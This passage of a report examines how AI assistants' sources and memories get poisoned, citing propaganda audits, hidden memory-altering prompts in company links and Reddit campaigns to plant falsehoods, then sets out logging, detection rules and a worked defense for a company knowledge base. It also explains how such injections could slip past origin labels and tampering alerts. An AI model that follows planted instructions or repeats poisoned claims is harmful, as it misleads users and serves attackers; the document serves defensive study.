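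NPR found some evidence that poor sources affected the answers. Claude cited state-aligned sources more often when it failed to debunk a narrative than when it succeeded. In a working paper cited by NPR, Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and others found that AI tools are less accurate when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. This supports the data-void explanation but does not show who created the void.

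The think tank Demos examined one operation, the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which presents itself as a human rights group and is under EU and US sanctions. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that the researchers took 50 narratives from ten of its articles and questioned five models about them in English, French and German. They judged that 16.6% of the answers served the operation's interests. Another 30.9% discussed the subject without mentioning that the source was under sanctions, and 52% rejected or debunked the claims in some way.

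Miller (2026), the lead author, argues in *AI Manipulation* that the operation deliberately targeted AI systems. Miller reports that the 3,000 answers cited its content through 437 different links, which made one source look like many, and that 98% of the pages Demos checked allowed AI crawlers to extract text without limit. Many ordinary websites also place no restrictions on crawlers, so the 98% figure would be more informative with a comparison rate for those sites. A critic, in flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG*, accepts that leading questions about invented stories can draw out propaganda but disputes that this proves anyone built the sites to influence AI.

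| Audit | Date | Sample | What counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alyukov and colleagues | Tested April 2025 | 416 answers, four chatbots | Supported a false claim | 5% |
| NPR | Tested July 2026 | 180 answers, six chatbots | Did not clearly debunk the narrative | About 25% |
| Demos | Published July 2026 | 3,000 answers, five models | Served the operation's interests | 16.6% |
| GDI | Published October 2026 | 256 answers, two models | Repeated the claim, with or without a warning | About 70% |

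These shares do not show a trend over time or a ranking of chatbots. A broader definition alone can greatly change the result. A March 2026 study by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies reported state-aligned propaganda in 57% of responses, according to AllSides' *Study warns AI chatbots amplify foreign propaganda* (2026). But the underlying concern was how often AI tools cite state-aligned media, and a chatbot can cite such a source to explain why it is unreliable. Demos also tested some models through developer interfaces, including an OpenAI model that has since been retired, so its results may not match what people see in current apps.

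Auditors also choose their own questions, so audits cannot show how often ordinary users encounter this material. Web traffic provides partial evidence. The Ukrainian report *Найпопулярніші чат-боти піарять сайти з російською пропагандою* (24tv.ua) describes at least 300,000 visits from chatbots to sanctioned or pro-Kremlin media sites between October and December 2025. People evidently follow such links, but the figures do not show whether the chatbots had endorsed the sites or warned against them.

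### Attempts to change what assistants remember

Microsoft (2026) provides the clearest count of attempts in real use. Its security researchers monitored links to AI assistants in email traffic for 60 days and found over 50 different hidden instructions from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health and legal services.

The instructions were in links, often behind website buttons that offered to summarize a page. Clicking one opened the user's AI assistant with a prompt already filled in. Along with a request for a summary, the prompt included an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future conversations. The links therefore targeted the assistant's saved memory about that user, not a shared knowledge base.

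All 31 were real businesses promoting themselves, not criminal groups. Freely available software let them add the buttons without much technical knowledge. Microsoft counted attempts, not successful changes to memory, and reports that their effects varied between assistants and over time. In several cases, its researchers could no longer reproduce behavior reported earlier. The researchers do not say how many links they examined, so the count cannot be turned into a rate.

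This kind of attack could evade an origin label because the request arrives through the user's own click, so a system that labels memories by channel might record it as something the user said. In a system like Karunanidhi's, that memory would then rank above equally similar memories from untrusted channels. Microsoft also warns that an assistant told to trust a website may extend that trust to strangers' comments on the site.

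The evidence above shows widespread attempts, but David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the security company Conscia, said in November 2026 that attackers were not yet using memory poisoning broadly and that most demonstrations still came from security researchers (IT Pro, *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*). His statement is compatible with that evidence if "attackers" means criminals or spies and not companies seeking customers. But it is based on an expert's impression rather than a measurement, and the same article notes that a poisoned memory may have no visible effect for weeks or months.

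### Other attempts seen in use

Some poisoning attempts use public posts instead of saved memories. After a draft of the Cornell Tech paper became public, moderators of a Reddit forum about medical supplements said people were already trying to influence AI answers through posts on the forum, and they changed their moderation practices. Zhang and colleagues then simulated such an attack with 460 questions about supplements. The altered text reached the agent in 99 cases, and the agent mentioned a nonexistent compound in 46 reports (10%). The simulation did not measure whether the real posts affected AI answers.

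Another Reddit group openly tries to feed false information to AI systems. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* reports that the group has 46,000 followers and once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state that President Trump had died of rabies. A false claim can reach an answer even when it contradicts abundant news coverage, although one success doesn't show how often the group fails.

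Public assistants have also cited government-linked sites. In a 2026 audit, NewsGuard asked Microsoft's Copilot how many people in Taiwan had signed a petition to impeach the president. Copilot cited an article from a network of 13 fake news sites that the Chinese government reportedly controls. The article was several months old, so a check for sudden new agreement on the day of the question would not have flagged it.

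None of these reports describes an attacker poisoning a company's private knowledge base. Such attacks may be rare, or companies may not notice or publicize them, and the public evidence does not show which. Laboratory success rates do not show how common attacks are, because they measure what happens after someone has launched one.

### Which indicators were visible, and to whom

The table shows which indicators might have been useful in these cases. Most entries are inferences from public descriptions, because nobody ran the four indicators as detectors. The "trust" entry refers to a change in what the assistant remembers about a source, since the attempts Microsoft found did not involve a numerical score.

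| Case | Indicator probably visible | To whom | Indicators probably absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One altered forum page (simulation) | Shallow provenance of the new comment | The forum's moderators, who can inspect the account | Convergence and contradiction, as only one comment mentions the product |
| Fake brands with apparent support (simulation) | Shallow provenance, and convergence on a new brand | Someone who checks the certificates or compares the pages | Contradiction, if no genuine page mentions the brand |
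| Apollo-9 | Convergence | Anyone who searches for the name and compares publication dates | Contradiction |
| Pravda network | Convergence and shallow provenance | Researchers who map the sites and trace their articles | Contradiction, on subjects without other coverage |
| Volnoye claim | Shallow provenance | Users who received Claude's explanation of the sources | Contradiction, unless another source describes who controls the village |
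| Instructions aimed at assistant memory | A change in trust | Users who check their saved memories, and possibly the assistant's provider | Convergence within one user's memory, and contradiction |
| False report of the president's death | Convergence and contradiction | Members of the Reddit group, and anyone who checks the news | None clearly absent |

No case includes measurements of embedding drift. In the Cornell Tech simulation, 13 added words typically made up between 0.1% and 3.1% of the retrieved text, so any shift in its average embedding would probably have been small.

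An indicator may also be visible to someone other than the person or agent that needs it. A forum moderator can see that a new account posted the same recommendation in several threads, while the agent may receive only a well-known site's address and a short extract. An email provider can find the same promotional instruction in messages to thousands of people, but each recipient sees only one button.

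Testing the indicators properly would require records that public reports rarely include. For every answer, a researcher would need the searches, the full text of each retrieved page and the date the false claim first appeared there. For assistant memory, the researcher would also need to know when the system created an entry, which channel it came through and whether later answers used it. Microsoft's email and click logs can show that someone opened a suspicious link, but they can't show by themselves whether the assistant saved the instruction.

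Citations only partly replace these records. GDI found that Claude Sonnet 5 searched the web in two ways, only one of which produced citations, so the researchers had to look for sources in the text of the answers. NPR cites a study from Washington University in St. Louis which found that about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI summaries were not supported by the cited pages. An outside auditor who sees only the answer and its links may therefore miss the passage that caused an error, and cannot tell whether checking that passage's origin would have caught the error.

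## Monitoring a knowledge base in operation

A company that runs its own knowledge base can keep records that outside auditors lack, such as who submitted each passage and what the retriever returned on a particular day. It has to start keeping them before an attack, because it cannot reconstruct them later.

### What to record

The table lists the records a company would need to compute the four indicators.

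| Record | When the system makes it | Why a monitor needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Writer (the account that logged in) | Entry | To trace a claim and count separate sources |
| Channel | Entry | To set trust levels and see whether agreement crosses channels |
| Time of arrival, and the date from which the claim applies | Entry | To measure how fast sources converge and to separate old rules from new ones |
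| Parent document | Entry, and whenever a program rewrites the text | To count steps back to the evidence root and find copies |
| Version, including edited and deleted text | Storage | To find conflicts that an edit introduced and to restore earlier text |
| Embedding and embedding model | Storage | To measure drift without mixing two models' numbers |
| Trust score, with the reason for each change | Storage | To measure trust drift |
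| Question, passages retrieved and answer | Retrieval | To measure drift around one question and find who received a false answer |

The system itself has to record who wrote each entry and when, rather than copy these details from the document. MITRE ATLAS (2026) describes an attack in which part of a stored entry imitates a separate search result. The attacker may be able to choose the imitation's title, author and creation date. Operators cannot delete the false result on its own, because the database stores it only as part of the larger entry. The retrieval log should therefore keep the exact text that the reader model received. This would also reveal edits made after retrieval, which leave the stored copy unchanged.

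For the contradiction rate, the company also needs to record how many claims it checked and which version of the checker it used. Otherwise, a rise caused by a more sensitive checker could look like an attack. For drift, it should keep the old text so that it can compute a new baseline when it changes the embedding model. Running the same test questions every day would also help, because the results would not depend on what customers asked.

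These logs may contain personal information from customers' questions, and that information is harder to delete from a log that nobody can alter.

### What official and industry guidance asks for

The most detailed official guidance is *AI Data Security* (2025), by the NSA, CISA and FBI with counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. It recommends that organizations keep a signed, append-only record of data changes. Whoever revises the data should sign the revision, and the database should store it as a new entry. The guidance also recommends computing a hash of the data, a short code that changes if the content does.

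Some training datasets are lists of web addresses, and anyone who buys an expired address can replace the content there. Hashes address this risk. The agencies report that gaining enough control to poison such a dataset often costs about $1,000, and cost only $60 in one case. A knowledge base that crawls the web faces a similar risk, but a changed hash would be a weak sign of poisoning because honest publishers edit their pages too.

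Most of the agencies' advice concerns training data, and two parts of it are hard to apply to a knowledge base. The first is to rely on consensus when using web data. For example, a developer could trust an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites, which would be harder for an attacker to arrange. In a knowledge base, however, the same kind of agreement between sources may be a sign of poisoning. The two ideas are compatible if the websites are independent, but the agencies do not explain how to establish that.

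The second is a rule of thumb that gradual change probably means ordinary drift and abrupt change probably means poisoning. The agencies cite no study for this. In a knowledge base, the rule could be wrong in both cases, since an attacker can add one passage a week and a company can change its refund policy overnight.

MITRE ATLAS recommends logging a model's inputs and outputs and the data that agents access, and keeping a full history of datasets. For agent memory, it also recommends recording the source of every update, keeping known good versions, and watching for unusually frequent updates or notes that an agent repeatedly writes itself. ATLAS does not link its entries on logging or dataset history to RAG poisoning, but it does link red teaming, in which a company's own testers place controlled false content in the sources its system reads. MITRE's separate catalogue of defenses, D3FEND,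 has a page for RAG poisoning but does not yet connect the attack to any defenses.

MITRE ATLAS rates RAG poisoning as "Demonstrated". According to its *Updates* (2025), this means someone has shown the attack to work in a security exercise or on a realistic system. The next level, "Realized", requires a real incident. The rating fits the lack of public reports of attackers poisoning a company's private knowledge base.

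OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* recommends keeping detailed retrieval logs that nobody can alter, auditing the knowledge base regularly, and accepting data only from trusted and verified sources. Taken literally, the last recommendation would exclude most of the retailer's support tickets.

RAND lists signals for scoring a source, including citation counts, institutional affiliation and how well a document fits the topic. An attacker could imitate some of these signals, as AuthChain does by claiming institutional backing. Several of RAND's suggestions for checking documents come from companies' websites.

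#### Which recommendations rest on tests

None of these publications gives a detection rate for its recommendations on a poisoned knowledge base. The sources they cite mostly establish the risks. The agencies do cite experiments on detecting drift, but those used medical images. Some of the experiments described earlier test similar ideas:

| Recommendation | Made by | Closest test |
|---|---|---|
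| Sign revisions | NSA, CISA and FBI | Feretzakis and Papaspyridis rejected all 12 attacks on an update's structure but did worse on false content |
| Use only trusted sources | OWASP | Karunanidhi found that strong trust weighting reduced the harm from poison but hid true answers from untrusted channels |
| Rely on claims that many sites repeat | NSA, CISA and FBI | In a simulation by Metales and colleagues, accepting any claim with three reports let in every copied false claim |
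| Record the source of each memory | MITRE ATLAS | Louck's origin labels blocked unsafe actions but not false answers |
| Treat abrupt change as a likely attack | NSA, CISA and FBI | None found |
| Keep retrieval logs | OWASP and MITRE ATLAS | None found that measures detection |

The shortage of tests is typical of the research as a whole. Xu and colleagues place four defenses at the knowledge base, of which two concern provenance and two trace a wrong answer after the fact. Their survey also found that few defenses of any kind had been tested against an attacker who knew how they worked.

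### An alert for changes to the store

Some companies can already buy software that watches for tampering. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Knowledge Base or RAG Data Source Tampering* is a detection rule for Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that can host a company's knowledge base. Every five minutes, the rule searches Amazon's activity log for eight actions:

- adding documents directly or deleting them
- starting a job that imports documents from a data source
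- creating, changing or deleting a data source
- changing or deleting the knowledge base itself

The rule triggers an alert only when an action succeeds and the account has not performed such an action within the rule's lookback period. It should therefore flag an employee in marketing who suddenly connects a new data source. The usual import program, which runs every night, triggers an alert only the first time.

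This design avoids constant false alarms, but it also prevents the rule from detecting false content on a web page that the system crawls normally. Suppose the retailer's knowledge base imports a public forum every night, and an attacker posts the false 180-day limit there without touching the retailer's Amazon account. The log shows a familiar program running the same job as the night before, and the rule does not check the imported text. An attacker who steals the import program's credentials could also go undetected, because the rule checks whether an account is new to these actions, not who is using it.

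Amazon does not log the direct addition and deletion of documents unless the customer turns this logging on. Elastic calls these operations the main route for poisoning and warns that the rule gives only partial coverage if they are not logged.

After an alert, Elastic advises checking whether it matches an approved change and whether the company owns the data source. Planned maintenance and automatic deployments are likely causes of false alarms. If the change was unauthorized, the company should suspend the affected knowledge base and data source, restore a known good version, and replace the account's credentials. Elastic does not report how often the rule catches an attack or raises a false alarm.

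The rule is most useful for checking provenance, because it identifies unfamiliar accounts that have changed the store. It does not measure convergence, drift or contradictions, so a company would need to examine the passages to find those.

### How many alerts would be real

Suppose a company sorts its passages into 10,000 groups by subject, and 10 of the groups contain poison. It checks each group for unusually similar passages, using a test that catches 85.8% of poisoned groups and wrongly flags 1.8% of clean ones. These rates come from the benchmark by Lee and Kim on paraphrased passages. The expected numbers of alerts are

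$$10 \times 0.858 \approx 9 \text{ true}, \qquad 9{,}990 \times 0.018 \approx 180 \text{ false}$$

Only about one alert in 22 would be real. At ten minutes per alert, a reviewer would need about 31 hours to check them all.

A second check could reduce this work. Suppose it examines the origin of the flagged passages, catches 80% of the poisoned groups and wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones. These two rates are assumptions, since nobody has measured them for such a check. If its mistakes are independent of the first check's, the groups that both checks flag would number

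$$8.58 \times 0.80 \approx 7 \text{ true}, \qquad 179.8 \times 0.05 \approx 9 \text{ false}$$

Nearly half of the remaining alerts would be real, and reviewing them would take less than three hours. The company would miss three poisoned groups instead of one, however. It could instead investigate any group that either check flags:

| Groups investigated | Poisoned groups found | False alerts | Poisoned groups missed |
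|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the first check | 8.6 | 180 | 1.4 |
| Flagged by both checks | 6.9 | 9 | 3.1 |
| Flagged by either check | 9.7 | 670 | 0.3 |

Independence is a strong assumption. A real policy change produces several similar passages at once, and staff may write about it before anyone links their text to the approved policy. Both checks might then flag the same clean groups. If the second check wrongly flagged 30% of the first check's false alerts instead of 5%, 54 of those alerts would remain instead of nine.

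The 1.8% figure is also too low here because Lee and Kim measured it on pairs of passages. If the rate for a whole group were about 24%, as estimated earlier, the first check would raise about 2,400 false alerts, and about 120 would remain after the second. A company should measure these rates on its own documents before deciding how many reviewers it needs.

### Responses and the cost of a wrong one

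Because so many alerts are false, a company needs responses that do little harm when the flagged passages are genuine. It can start with a mild response and move to a stronger one as evidence accumulates.

| Response | What the company does | Cost if the passages are genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Marks the passages as unconfirmed | The model or the customer may distrust a correct answer |
| Cap | Limits how many retrieved passages can come from the suspicious source | True evidence may lose its place to less relevant text |
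| Quarantine | Keeps the passages but stops retrieving them | The assistant may give an outdated answer or none |
| Human review | Asks someone with authority over the subject | Staff lose time, and the queue delays other cases |
| Roll back | Restores an earlier version | The company loses genuine changes made since then |

Even a label can make a model reject true claims, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did with labeled reprints, so a company should test how its reader model responds to labels. A cap on untrusted passages is untested, and even a strict cap could let one false passage through.

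Quarantine is more reliable against passages the company has identified, because the reader model never receives them. But if the company automatically quarantined every group the first check flagged, it would remove about 180 clean groups along with the nine poisoned ones. With both checks, it would still remove more clean groups than poisoned ones.

Rolling back can fail in two ways. If the poison was added before the restored version was saved, the rollback will restore it too. If an agent has already summarized a false passage, the summary may remain in the agent's memory after the passage is removed. The company can use the record of parent documents to find such summaries, provided the agent recorded what it had read.

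#### When the attacker wants an alert

An attacker may also want the company to remove true content. If the company automatically quarantines both sides of every contradiction, one false support ticket that contradicts the real refund policy could take the policy out of use. New passages that closely copy the policy could have the same effect by triggering a convergence check. False customer reports create a similar risk for tracing tools such as RAGOrigin.

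The company can reduce this risk by acting on the newest and least traceable passages first. An alert that depends on an unverified ticket should not be enough to remove an approved policy without human review. This rule would also protect a policy that an attacker had changed through an approved account, so a second person needs to approve changes to such documents when they are made.

A large number of alerts could delay the review of a real attack, even if the company never removes anything automatically. At ten minutes each, 500 extra alerts would take a reviewer about 83 hours. It would help to combine alerts about the same claim into one case and to review claims about money or safety first.

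### The refund attack, day by day

Suppose the six false refund passages arrive over six days. The retailer starts with 20 refund claims, four of which state the 30-day limit, and its contradiction checker makes no mistakes. The table shows what the monitor would record if the retailer did nothing. The drift column uses the running sum from the earlier example, applied daily, with an alarm above 0.10.

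| Day | New passage | Passages stating 180 days | Contradiction rate | Running sum for drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Support ticket | 1 | 24% | 0 |
| 2 | Support ticket | 2 | 27% | 0.02 |
| 3 | Wiki edit | 3 | 30% | 0.07 |
| 4 | Support ticket | 4 | 33% | 0.15 |
| 5 | Uploaded file | 5 | 36% | 0.26 |
| 6 | Wiki edit | 6 | 38% | 0.40 |

**Day 1.** The first ticket conflicts with all four genuine claims. Five of the 21 claims are now in conflict, which triggers the contradiction alarm. The company can trace the ticket only to an account name that nobody has checked, while it can trace the 30-day limit to the legal department. It responds cautiously by labeling the ticket's passage as unconfirmed, but the passage may already be changing some answers.

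On day 2, a second ticket repeats the claim. The company allows at most one ticket among the passages retrieved for any refund question, so the two cannot appear together.

On day 3, the wiki edit comes through a staff channel, so the cap on tickets does not apply to it. Three passages from two channels now contain the same new claim. The company quarantines all three, keeps the four older passages in use, and asks the legal department whether the policy has changed. It also stops updating trust scores for these channels, because the false passages might otherwise raise each other's scores.

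**Day 4.** The third ticket goes straight into quarantine because it contains a claim already under review. The legal department replies that nobody approved a 180-day limit. Without the quarantine, the drift alarm would not have sounded until today.

On day 5, the company holds the uploaded file before it enters the knowledge base. If someone had instead added the file directly to a Bedrock knowledge base from an account that had never done so, Elastic's rule would have raised an alert, as long as the company had turned on logging for document changes. The rule would probably have missed the tickets and wiki edits because the usual import program brings them in.

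On day 6, the second wiki edit also goes into quarantine. If the log shows that the same staff account made both edits, the company can suspend that account and investigate whether someone stole its password. The company restores only the two wiki pages, because rolling back the whole knowledge base would also discard a week of genuine tickets and edits.

On day 7, the company searches the retrieval log for answers that used any of the false passages. These answers most likely date from the first three days. The company corrects them with the customers who received them, or decides to honor the longer limit for those customers. It also looks for summaries the assistant made from the false passages.

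If the retailer had really extended its refund window, the first three days could have looked the same. The legal department would have confirmed the change on day 4, and the retailer would have released the quarantined passages and updated the four old ones. Before then, the assistant might have wrongly told some customers they were too late for a refund. The retailer could avoid this by recording the approved policy before anyone writes about it, so that each new passage can name the policy as its parent document.
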